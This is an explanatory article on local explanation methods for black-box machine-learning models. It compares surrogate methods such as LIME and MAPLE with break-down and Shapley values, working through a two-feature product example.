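# Local surrogate models and conditional expectations as ways to explain a black-box prediction

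## Explaining one prediction of a black-box model

A machine-learning model turns a list of input values, called features, into a prediction. For example, it might predict a patient's risk of heart attack from their age, sex and smoking habits. A linear regression's prediction is a sum with one coefficient per feature, so a reader can see how each feature enters the result. A random forest or a neural network may have thousands of parameters, and reading them one by one explains very little. A black-box model is a fitted prediction function f that someone can query for outputs but whose internals they do not inspect. Methods for explaining a single prediction estimate what each feature contributed to it, mostly from such queries.

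People want such explanations even for models that predict well. The introduction to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files and a wolf-versus-dog classifier that relied on snow in the background. Neither flaw lowered the model's score on test data. In *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, Staniak and Biecek (2018) retell a similar case of two classifiers that sorted texts as Christian or atheist. The one with the better test score often based its predictions on irrelevant words such as prepositions. Researchers discovered this only when they looked at explanations of its predictions.

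The explained observation, x*, is the input whose prediction f(x*) needs explaining. An explanation of that prediction is local, whereas a global explanation describes the model's average behavior over a dataset. An explanation is post-hoc if a separate procedure produces it after training, and model-agnostic if that procedure uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's book, reduces model-agnostic methods to four steps: sample from the data, change the sampled values, get the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. Most disputes about these methods concern how to generate the changed inputs and how to aggregate the predictions.

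The explanation is usually a feature attribution, which *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines as a vector containing each feature's estimated importance for that prediction. Many methods also require local accuracy, which means that a baseline, commonly the average prediction, plus all the attributions must equal f(x*) exactly. If the average risk in a heart-attack model is 10% and one patient's is 25%, the attributions for age, sex and smoking must sum to 15 percentage points, but local accuracy doesn't determine how those points are divided among the three features.

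### A picture with two features

A simple example is the model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2. Both features are normally distributed with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so high values of one mostly come with high values of the other. The observation to explain is x* = (2, 1), which gives f(x*) = 2. The average prediction is 0.8, because the average product of two such features equals their correlation. In a locally accurate attribution that starts from this average, the contributions of x1 and x2 must therefore add up to 1.2. Dividing this amount between them is awkward because each feature's effect depends on the other. When x2 is 0, for example, changing x1 does not change the prediction.

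Plotted with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the population forms a tilted oval cloud of dots. The joint distribution describes how often each pair of values occurs. The marginal distribution of x2 covers all the dots, regardless of their x1 values, and has average 0 and standard deviation 1. The conditional distribution of x2 given x1 = 2 covers only the dots in a thin vertical strip at x1 = 2. In that strip x2 is higher and varies less, with average 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6. The observation being explained has x2 = 1, which is one standard deviation below the strip's average, so it is not unusual.

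Suppose we hold x1 at 2, leave x2 free, and average the output of f. Averaging over the strip gives the conditional expectation, E[f(X1, X2) | X1 = 2]. Averaging over the marginal distribution of x2 gives the marginal expectation, E[f(2, X2)], which many papers call interventional. For any number of features, the expected response v(S) is the average output when the features in a set S stay at their values in x*. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditional and marginal versions as the two most common choices for v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that, in general, the two agree only when the features are independent.

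With a correlation of 0.8, the gap is large. About 16% of draws from the marginal distribution have x2 below −1, but among members of the population with x1 = 2, fewer than one in 100,000 do. The marginal average therefore includes off-distribution points, artificial inputs that combine values that do not occur together in the data. This is not a problem for the product x1·x2, because the formula holds everywhere, but it may matter a good deal for a fitted model, because the training data did little to constrain its output at those points.

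Another tool is weighted least squares. Ordinary least squares picks the line a + b·x that minimises the sum of squared errors. The weighted version multiplies each squared error by a weight w before adding, so it minimises Σ w·(y − a − b·x)². For example, the curve y = x² has outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. With equal weights, the best line through these points has slope 3. If the point at x = 3 has a weight of zero, the slope falls to 2, which is the curve's own slope at x = 1. The line with slope 2 describes the curve better near x = 1, and the difference between the two lines comes entirely from the weights. With several features, the procedure is the same and returns one coefficient for each feature.

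### Surrogate models and conditional expected responses

Staniak and Biecek compared four R packages and described the main difference between them as "surrogate models vs. conditional expected responses". A surrogate method, such as LIME or live, runs the black box on artificial points near or derived from x*, fits a simple model to the outputs, usually by weighted least squares, and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation. A conditional-response method, such as break-down or Shapley values, fixes some features at their values in x* and averages the black box's output over the rest. The contribution of each feature is the change in that average when that feature is also fixed.

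Staniak and Biecek define the expected response as a conditional expectation. Because they do not know the joint distribution, they estimate the expectation by writing the fixed values into every row of the data and averaging the model's outputs, which estimates the marginal expectation rather than the conditional one.

*Introduction to Instance-level Exploration*, a chapter of a later textbook by Biecek and Burzykowski, makes the same distinction based on the user's question. One user may want to know why a prediction differs from the average and how to distribute the difference among the features; another may want to know how the prediction function behaves near x*. In a wine example from the 2018 article, the predicted quality is 5.03 and the average is 5.61, so the gap to distribute is about 0.58 points. A local surrogate for the same wine instead gives slopes, such as how much the predicted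 quality would change if the wine had slightly more alcohol. The two explanations can differ even for a linear model, where a feature with a steep slope contributes nothing to the gap if its value equals the population average.

### Why there is usually no right answer to check against

Different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies four methods to one positive prediction from a neural network for diabetes. Under SHAP, a way of computing Shapley values, the person's body-mass index counted against diabetes. Under Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to x*, it counted towards diabetes. Whether the person falls ill can help settle a dispute about the prediction, but no later event shows how much of the prediction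 was due to body-mass index.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes the obstacle as a contradiction, because if researchers could extract the true importance of every feature from a black box, it would not be a black box, and nobody would need the explanation. This is right, but even knowing the model's exact function would not settle what the true importance is. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference point, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives x1 nothing and x2 the full 1, since only x2 changes between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both results are correct for the comparison they make. Even linear models, the most transparent kind, have more than one candidate for the true attribution. Some benchmarks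 that Rawal and colleagues criticise use the coefficients themselves, which are the same for every observation. Staniak and Biecek multiply each coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so the attribution varies between observations.

Changing the comparison group can reverse an explanation's conclusion. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained one model's valuation of one football goalkeeper by comparing him with three groups. His score of 82 for goalkeeping reflexes raised the valuation strongly when he was compared with all players, raised it less when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it when he was compared with the most highly valued goalkeepers. Someone advising him on how to raise his value would presumably want the last comparison, and would be misled by the default comparison with all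 players.

An explanation can be faithful to the process that generated the data or to the behaviour of the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate the two because the model may depend on different features from those that determine the outcome. Suppose a model predicts the outdoor temperature from a thermometer reading and a measurement of the thermometer's drift. The drift has nothing to do with the weather, but a good model subtracts it from the reading, so changing it changes the prediction. An attribution that gives drift a large share is therefore faithful to the model but misleading about the weather. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object that popular methods systematically attribute importance to features that are independent of the prediction target. They argue that these methods do not address well-defined problems, and that researchers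 should define the problem formally before designing a method for it. Even if they are right, faithfulness to the model may still be the proper standard when the model is being audited.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs can assess explanation methods without a known correct explanation to compare against. They start from a definition and establish what follows for every function in some class. Günther and colleagues take all the functions that would give the same prediction at x*, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, by a standard measure from learning theory. SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees in general, but they are for trees of small depth. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, covers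 methods that satisfy local accuracy and are linear in the model. For a sufficiently rich class of models, a feature can receive any attribution regardless of how the model behaves near x*, so the same attribution is compatible with an output that rises as the feature increases and with one that falls. Neither theorem establishes how often models fitted to real data behave like the constructed ones.

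In a simulation, the researcher writes the function or generates the data, and so can work out an answer in advance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one component of a synthetic input, take the drop in the model's output as that component's true importance, and score explanation methods against it. Synthetic data let them do this without the artefacts that removal leaves in natural data. The true importance still depends on how importance is defined. For x1·x2 at (2, 1), with zero standing for "removed", the same rule gives each feature an importance of 2, because setting either one to zero reduces the prediction from 2 to 0. These values add up to 4, but a locally accurate attribution with a baseline of zero must add up to the prediction of 2, so it could not match them. When researchers generate the data and then train a model on them, the model may also rely on features other than the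 intended ones. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that high accuracy suggests but does not guarantee that the model uses the intended features.

On real data, researchers mostly fall back on indirect tests. A common one replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values and checks whether the prediction changes much. Akhavan Rahnama objects that a poor result could be due to either the explanation or the model. In his example, LIME correctly marks the body of a bird in a photograph as important, but the image classifier still returns a bird label after the tester blanks out the body. The test counts against LIME, although the classifier may be unreliable on such pictures. Rawal and colleagues add that these tests may favour explanation methods that perturb inputs in the same way. Real data are much better for finding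 out whether methods disagree on the models people use, how stable their results are, and how long they take to compute.

User studies measure whether an explanation helps people. Rawal and colleagues report that, of roughly 300 papers proposing new methods, only one in seven included a user study and one in three offered only anecdotes. Baer and colleagues asked 200 participants to predict a simulated AI's classifications of time series. The explanation was a highlighted region, which overlapped the region that actually determined the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but it did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. So people may do about as well with a somewhat wrong explanation as with a right one, and their success does not show that the explanation was correct. Some participants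 predicted the classifications accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

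## What a local surrogate computes

The best-known local surrogate method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

The loss L measures how badly g imitates the black box f. It is a weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², over a set of artificial points z. The kernel π(z) = exp(−D(x*, z)²/σ²) gives each point a weight that falls with its distance D from x*, and the bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. The penalty Ω keeps g simple. For a linear g, Ribeiro and colleagues make Ω infinite when more than K coefficients are nonzero, so the user sees at most K features. Finding the best K features exactly takes too long, so they pick K features with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients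 to exactly zero, and then refit those K by least squares.

The remaining symbol, z′, is a version of z that a person can read, usually a list of zeros and ones. For a text, each entry records whether a word is present. For a table of numbers, each entry records whether a feature lies in the same range as in x*. The black box receives z and the surrogate receives only z′, so the surrogate cannot use any information that z′ leaves out.

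This objective doesn't specify how to sample the points z, and the kernel can only reweight points already drawn. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats LIME as one combination of three separate choices: how to represent the data, how to sample points, and which simple model to fit. Most of what follows is about sampling, because changing it alone changes the explanation a great deal.

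### Default LIME on a table of data

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what LIME's public Python code does by default when all d features are numeric.

1. It cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set, and records the mean and standard deviation of the data in each bin.
2. To make an artificial point, it picks one of the four bins at random for each feature separately. It then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, truncated at the bin's edges. It makes 5,000 such points.
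3. It queries f at every point.
4. It encodes each point as zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the point falls in the same bin as x*.
5. It gives each point the weight exp(−m/2σ²), where m is the number of features on which the point's bin differs from that of x*. The bandwidth σ is √(0.75d).
6. It fits a linear model to the zeros and ones by ridge regression, which is weighted least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients.

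A coefficient from this procedure measures the effect of a feature's value being in a particular bin, rather than a slope. In an example from Sokol and colleagues, x* has x1 = 4, which falls in a bin from 2 to 7. The coefficient for x1 describes the effect on the prediction of having x1 between 2 and 7, compared with having it anywhere else.

Because step 2 draws each feature separately, the samples lose every correlation in the data. In the two-feature example, about 1 in 600 members of the population has x1 in the top quarter and x2 in the bottom quarter, but LIME produces that combination in 1 of every 16 draws.

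The procedure is also much less local than its name suggests. For the wine data, which have 11 chemical measurements, about one draw in four million lands in the same bin as x* on all 11, so a run of 5,000 points will almost never contain one. The kernel does little to correct this. The most remote points, which differ from x* on every feature, have m = d and a weight of exp(−d/1.5d), or about 0.51, however many features there are. That is about half the weight of a point in the same box as x*. Accounts of the default bandwidth differ slightly. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) both give 0.75√d, which would lower the minimum weight to about 0.41.

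Binning also adds randomness. After LIME picks a bin, it must draw a value inside it before it can query f, and Sokol and colleagues identify this step as a source of the variation between runs. They point out that with tabular data, the method can instead draw real values first and bin them afterwards. This removes the extra draw but requires a sampler that already stays close to x*.

Researchers also use the name LIME for quite different settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports results for LIME with 200 Gaussian perturbations and a kernel width of 0.1. With a Gaussian kernel that narrow, a point half a unit from x* has a weight of a few millionths. We may learn very little about the default procedure from results with these settings, and vice versa.

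### What the coefficients converge to

Because the points are random, LIME's coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that they settle around fixed values as the number of points grows, provided that f is bounded and the regression has no ridge penalty. (With 5,000 points and the default bandwidth, the penalty makes virtually no difference.) Their formula looks complicated, but the independent draws allow it to be simplified. The coefficient of feature j converges to

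β_j = (weighted average of f over points that share x*'s bin on feature j) − (weighted average of f over points that do not).

The formula is linear in f, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, and the explanation of a random forest is the average of the explanations of its trees. A feature that f ignores gets zero credit, because its bin carries no information about the other features and the two averages are therefore equal. This result depends on the independent draws, which also create off-distribution points. If LIME drew correlated points, the bin of an ignored feature could carry information about where a used feature lies within its own bin, and the ignored feature could get some credit.

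The explanation depends only on which bins the measurements of x* fall in. Two wines in the same bins on all measurements therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If f gives them different predictions, the surrogate cannot match both, so LIME does not satisfy local accuracy. Two nearly identical wines on opposite sides of a bin edge can also get quite different explanations.

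For f = x1·x2 at x* = (2, 1), both feature values lie in the top quarter of a standard normal distribution. Default LIME does not distinguish between values in that quarter, so it gives both features the same coefficient, about 0.23. The slopes of f at x* are 1 for x1 and 2 for x2.

A surrogate's coefficient can also be zero when the model depends heavily on the feature. For a linear model, β_j is the model's own coefficient multiplied by the difference between the mean of feature j in x*'s bin and its mean over the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg drew features uniformly between −10 and 10 and explained a linear model at a central point. The surrogate's coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins but all close to zero with five, because the middle bin then has the same mean as the other four combined.

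The bandwidth can have a similar effect. In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) weighted points by their ordinary distance from x* instead of counting bins. For a linear f, the surrogate's coefficients were then proportional to the model's, but the constant of proportionality could be zero. It is zero when the weighted points are centred exactly on the middle of x*'s bin. For example, a standard normal feature with the value 0.6 has a bin from 0 to 0.67. At a bandwidth of about 0.88, the weighted points are centred on the middle of that bin, and the surrogate gives the feature a coefficient of zero however strongly the model depends on it.

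With the default weights, the bandwidth has no effect on the explanation of a linear model, but it can change the explanation of other models. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for a model fitted to the wine data, one of the explanation's coefficients changes sign as the bandwidth varies. The same happens with the function x1·(x2 − 0.5), which rises with x1 at the point (2, 1), with a slope of 0.5. Default LIME gives x1 a coefficient of about −0.7 there, because it samples widely scattered points, and at most of them x2 is below 0.5, where the function falls as x1 rises. The coefficient becomes positive only when the bandwidth drops below about 0.65, roughly half the default.

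Garreau and von Luxburg also write that all coefficients go to zero as the bandwidth shrinks. Their formula does not imply this, since for a linear model it does not contain the bandwidth. The shrinkage they observe in experiments probably comes from the ridge penalty, which dominates once nearly every point has a weight close to zero. They advise keeping the bandwidth large. That makes the coefficients more stable, but they then describe f over most of its range, and in the limit of infinite bandwidth the kernel has no effect.

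LIME can produce another artefact when it explains tree-based models. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression tree on a function of two features that is flat except for one bump. They then used LIME to explain predictions at points far from the bump but in the same bin on the first feature. LIME gave that feature a high coefficient even though the model was flat around these points, because the bin also contained points on the bump. They expect the problem to be less visible with many features, where points are less likely to line up with a bump in this way.

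### Slopes as average gradients

Some implementations, such as the R package iml according to Garreau and von Luxburg, skip the bins and fit the surrogate to the original feature values. The coefficients are then ordinary slopes. If the weighted points follow a normal distribution, each coefficient equals the average slope of f in that feature over the weighted points.

The proof for one feature takes a few lines. Let q be a normal density with mean m and variance v. Its derivative is q′(x) = −(x − m)·q(x)/v. Integration by parts then gives

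∫ (x − m)·f(x)·q(x) dx = v · ∫ f′(x)·q(x) dx.

The left side is the covariance of x and f(x). Dividing it by the variance v gives the least-squares slope, which therefore equals the average of f′. The version for several features, known as Stein's lemma, replaces v with a covariance matrix and f′ with the gradient, which lists f's slope in each feature. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses the lemma to prove that a LIME-style surrogate with Gaussian perturbations gives, in expectation, the same explanation as SmoothGrad, a method that averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input. A tree is flat between its jumps, so the average has to count each jump as a very steep slope.

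The formula is easy to apply to the two-feature example. The gradient of x1·x2 is (x2, x1), so its average is the centre of the weighted points with the two coordinates swapped. For a kernel exp(−‖x − x*‖²/2σ²) and independent normal sampling with mean μ and variance s², *Explaining the Explainer* gives this centre as (σ²μ + s²x*)/(σ² + s²), a weighted average of μ and x*. For correlated data with mean zero and covariance matrix C, the centre is C(C + σ²I)⁻¹x*, where I is the identity matrix. The table shows the results for σ = 1.

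| Points drawn from | Kernel | Centre of the weighted points | Slopes for x1 and x2 | Surrogate's prediction at x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normals centred on x* | σ = 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.00 |
| Independent standard normals | σ = 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 1.50 |
| The correlated data | σ = 1 | (1.05, 0.88) | (0.88, 1.05) | 2.12 |
| The correlated data | none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.80 |

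The first three rows use the same black box, observation, kernel and simple model, and differ only in the sampling distribution. This difference determines whether x2 matters twice as much as x1 or only slightly more. Sampling from independent standard normals halves both slopes because most draws lie near the origin, where the function is flatter, and the kernel only partly corrects for this. With correlated data, the weighted points are centred near the diagonal, where the two features have similar values and therefore similar slopes.

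Without a kernel, the surrogate predicts the population average of 0.8 everywhere and gives both features zero. This is the correct least-squares answer for the whole population, but it is useless as an explanation of a prediction of 2. A narrower kernel would bring every row with a kernel closer to (1, 2), but fewer of the sampled points would have much weight, so the estimates would be noisier.

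### Changing one feature at a time, or using real data

The R package live, by Staniak and Biecek, makes many copies of x* and in each copy replaces the value of one feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the data. It then fits a linear model to f's outputs, using the original features as inputs instead of bins and weighting all the points equally instead of by distance.

In the two-feature example, half of live's points have x2 fixed at 1 and the other half have x1 fixed at 2. Along the first line f equals x1, and along the second it equals 2·x2. One linear surrogate fits both lines perfectly, with slopes (1, 2), even though many of the points are far from x*. Despite this perfect fit, the surrogate can describe the model poorly. At (0, 0) it predicts −2, while f gives 0. Since live never changes two features together, its points contain no information about how the features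 interact, and the user cannot detect this problem from the quality of the fit. Some of live's points are also off-distribution. When f curves along a feature, the equal weights make the slope reflect that feature's whole range.

Another R package, localModel, keeps LIME's zeros and ones but places the bins differently. According to ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package*, it first traces how f's output changes as one numeric feature varies and the others stay at their values in x*. It then fits a small decision tree to that curve and uses the interval around x*'s value as the bin. The bin's edges therefore fall where the model's output changes, unlike LIME's quartiles, which are set without using the model. To generate a sample point, localModel randomly selects features to move out of their intervals and draws each feature's value separately from the real data.

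MAPLE, introduced in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018), fits its surrogate only to training points. It first fits a random forest to the black box's predictions on the training data and uses the forest to determine which points count as neighbours of x*. In each tree, the training points in the same leaf as x* share a total weight of 1 equally, and MAPLE averages these weights over all the trees. It then fits a linear model with these weights, using the features that matter most in the forest.

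MAPLE's neighbourhoods tend to be narrow along features that change the model's output and wide along features that don't, whereas a distance kernel treats all directions alike. Because every point is a real observation, the neighbourhood keeps the correlations in the data, so in the two-feature example it would resemble the row for correlated data more than the row for independent normals. However, MAPLE needs a dataset, and real data may contain few points near an unusual x*.

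Plumb and colleagues also describe a failure caused by the adaptive neighbourhoods. If f jumps at some value of a feature, the trees split there, so all of x*'s neighbours lie on one side of the jump. The local slope can then be zero for a feature that has a large effect just beyond the edge of the neighbourhood. They suggest checking whether x* lies off-centre among its neighbours on that feature, which is a sign of a nearby jump. They test a surrogate by measuring its error at new points drawn around x*, because a surrogate that returns f(x*) everywhere has no error at x* but explains nothing. MAPLE had lower error than LIME in this test on several standard datasets.

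### Choosing the sampled points

Later work has tried to place the artificial points better. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) addresses a problem with the narrow kernel that LIME uses for images. With 20 on/off features and a kernel width of 0.25, a point that switches off half the features has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost all the sampled points therefore contribute almost nothing to the fit, the ridge penalty outweighs the data, and the coefficients are close to zero and vary with the random seed. GLIME instead multiplies the kernel into the sampling distribution, draws points from the product and weights them equally. This converges to the same coefficients with far fewer points. The GLIME-Gauss version draws points from a normal distribution centred on x*, which corresponds to the first row of the table above.

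The first change should help much less with default LIME on tables, because the weights there never fall below about 0.4 and few points are wasted. The evidence on tables is mixed. Chugh and colleagues repeatedly explained the same predictions of random forests on four tabular datasets and measured how far the five top-ranked features overlapped between runs, with 1 meaning complete agreement. GLIME scored lower than LIME on all four datasets (0.55 to 0.64 against 0.65 to 0.77). In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a little noise to the observation and compared the explanations before and after. Averaged over six datasets and three kinds of neural network, GLIME was slightly more stable than LIME (0.90 against 0.88), and the two imitated the black box equally well.

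EAGLE, a method by Chugh and colleagues, chooses the points one batch at a time. It starts with ten random points and fits a Bayesian linear regression, which estimates each coefficient and its uncertainty. From 1,000 candidates it selects the ten that best combine closeness to x* with the ability to reduce that uncertainty, queries f at those points, refits the regression and repeats. With 500 queries, EAGLE's overlap scores on the four tabular datasets were between 0.78 and 0.82, higher than LIME's on each. An explanation took about 8 seconds on one of the datasets, compared with 0.1 seconds for LIME.

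The proof that EAGLE converges assumes that f is linear plus random noise. For a linear f, every reasonable sampling distribution gives the same slopes, so the proof does not cover the problem in the two-feature example. When f curves, selecting informative points changes the region over which the surrogate averages. The method may then converge on the slopes of a region the user did not choose, even if its runs agree closely.

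ABLE, the method of Khadka and colleagues, looks for points where a classifier changes its decision. It draws 150 points close to x* and searches from each for a small change that flips the predicted class. From the flipped point it searches again for a small change that flips the class back. The two points lie on either side of the decision boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to all the pairs describes the boundary nearest to x*. Khadka and colleagues tested four search techniques, three of which need access to the model's gradients and one of which uses only queries.

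A surrogate fitted near the decision boundary describes something different from LIME's, which is fitted around x*. Suppose a classifier accepts every case in which x1·x2 is greater than 1. The boundary point nearest to x* = (2, 1) is about (1.87, 0.54). A small change in x2 affects the product twice as much as the same change in x1 at x*, and about 3.5 times as much at the boundary point. Someone who wants to know what would overturn a decision probably needs the boundary, but seeing how a predicted risk varies around a patient requires the slopes at x*.

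Khadka and colleagues report that ABLE explained on average 83% to 91% of the variance in the black box's outputs, depending on the search technique, while LIME explained about 50%. But they tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood had a radius of only 0.2, and most smooth models are close to linear over that distance, so part of ABLE's advantage may come from an easier test.

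Researchers have also replaced the linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* draws points from a ball around x* and fits a curve made of straight pieces. It reports lower error than LIME, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the new sampling from that of the new surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, keep LIME's general procedure but fit a decision tree with softened splits, and also get a closer fit. A more flexible surrogate can follow f over a wider region, but it no longer gives a single slope per feature, and it is still fitted only to f's outputs at the sampled points.

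Every surrogate therefore depends on an assumption about which cases count as similar to x*. Default LIME lets each feature take any value in its observed range, regardless of the others. With live, one feature varies over its whole range while the others stay fixed. MAPLE uses the real observations that a forest groups with x*. If f is linear around x*, slopes fitted to the original features hardly depend on this choice. Otherwise the user has to decide which cases matter. A winemaker who can raise the alcohol content without changing anything else needs points that vary only alcohol, near the wine's current level. An analyst describing how the model treats real wines needs points in which alcohol and density vary together, as they do in the data.

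## What conditional expected responses compute

Break-down and Shapley values measure how far the expected prediction moves as the feature values of x* become known one at a time. Their definitions require a rule for averaging over the features that are still unknown, but no kernel or bandwidth around x*. The standard estimators use a different averaging rule from the one in the published definitions.

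### From one hidden feature to every subset

Early methods hid one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe two such methods from 2008, one of them by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. In both, a feature's contribution is f(x*) minus the average output when that feature varies and all the others keep their values in x*. This fails when two features are redundant. In the logical expression 1 OR 1, changing either input alone leaves the result at 1, so both inputs get a contribution of zero and the result is unexplained. Contributions can also be too large. With the product x1·x2 at (2, 1), varying either feature alone brings the average output down to 0, so each feature gets a contribution of 2, and the contributions add up to twice the prediction.

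The remedy in the 2010 paper is to hide every subset of features. For each set S, Štrumbelj and Kononenko take the average output with the features in S held at their values in x*, and subtract the average output with nothing held. In the OR example, the average with nothing held is ¾, because three of the four input pairs give 1. Holding either input at 1 raises the average to 1, a gain of ¼, and holding both also gives a gain of ¼. The two separate gains add up to ½, which is ¼ more than the gain from holding both. They therefore record an interaction of −¼ between the inputs and split it equally, so each input gets ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛.

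With more features, the same calculation extends to pairs, triples and larger groups. A group's interaction is the part of its joint gain not accounted for by the smaller groups inside it, and its members share it equally. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that each feature's total share is its Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of cooperating players.

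Their 2010 averages treat all feature values as equally likely. For an age feature that runs from 0 to 100, this gives 95-year-olds the same weight as 30-year-olds. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, instead define the average as the model's expected output given the known values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended their approach, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the same expectation:

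v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x*_S].

This is the conditional expectation, where X_S stands for the features in S. When S is empty, v is the average prediction, and when S contains every feature, v is f(x*). *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) justifies using the mean rather than, say, the median because the mean is the guess at f(x*) with the smallest expected squared error for someone who knows only the features in S.

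In the two-feature example, members of the population with x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.6, so v({1}) = 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. Members with x2 = 1 have an average x1 of 0.8, so v({2}) = 0.8. The average prediction is also 0.8, and the prediction for x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 is 2. Someone who learns that x1 is 2 expects x2 to be high too, and so expects a product of 3.2. Learning that x2 is only 1 then lowers the expectation to 2.

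### Break-down: one order

Break-down fixes the features one at a time and credits each with the change in v. If x1 comes first, it gets 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, and x2 gets 2 − 3.2 = −1.2. If x2 comes first, it gets 0 and x1 gets 1.2. Both results are locally accurate, because the changes always add up to the difference between f(x*) and the average prediction. They differ because x1 and x2 have an interaction of −1.2, and break-down gives all of it to the feature that comes second.

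The 11 measurements in the wine data have almost 40 million possible orders. Staniak and Biecek choose one with a greedy search, which takes the best next step without looking further ahead. The step-up version starts with no features fixed. It tries each remaining feature, fixes the one that makes the largest difference, records the change in v and repeats. The step-down version starts with all features fixed and, at each step, frees the one that leaves the average closest to f(x*). Step-up therefore finds the most influential features first, while step-down leaves them until last.

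Two details in their article can mislead a reader implementing the method. The text describes the features in the set S as "relaxed", meaning free to vary, but the formulas hold them fixed. In the step-up listing, the comment describes a search for the feature that moves the average furthest from the baseline, but the formula measures the distance from f(x*). Suppose the baseline is 0 and the prediction is 10, and that fixing feature A alone gives an average of 8 while fixing B alone gives −1. The rule in the comment selects A, while the formula selects B. They probably intended the rule in the comment, since choosing B first moves the average away from the prediction. In the two-feature example, fixing x1 gives 3.2 and fixing x2 gives 0.8, which are equally far from the prediction of 2, so the formula produces a tie where the rule in the comment selects x1.

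A greedy search over p features needs about p²/2 averages, or 66 for the wine data. The successor package, iBreakDown, reduces this to a multiple of p, according to R-bloggers' *iBreakDown* (2019). It can do this by ranking the features once by how far each one alone moves the average, then fixing them in that order. The package also identifies and displays interactions. In the two-feature example, a separate entry for the interaction would give 2.4 for x1, 0 for x2 and −1.2 for the pair, regardless of the order. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) proposes a method of this kind, after examining how LIME, SHAP and break-down behave when a model contains interactions. Including interactions makes the explanation longer, since 11 features have 55 pairs.

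### Shapley values: all orders

The Shapley value of feature j is its average change in v over all orders. Many orders have the same features ahead of j, so the usual formula groups them. For M features,

φ_j = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in square brackets is the share of the M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, the first and last positions each account for a third of the orders. The middle position also accounts for a third, divided between the two features that could be ahead of j.

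With two features, the formula averages the two break-down results. In the example, x1 gets (2.4 + 1.2)/2 = 1.8 and x2 gets (−1.2 + 0)/2 = −0.6. The Shapley value for x2 is negative because x2 = 1 is low for a case with x1 = 2. It does not measure the effect of changing x2, so it can be negative even though a surrogate centred on x* gives x2 a slope of 2.

The case for Shapley values rests mainly on a uniqueness theorem. Aas and colleagues list four properties that no other way of dividing the total satisfies together:

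- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x*) minus the average prediction. This is local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to v whenever they join the same set get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other functions of S, the attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

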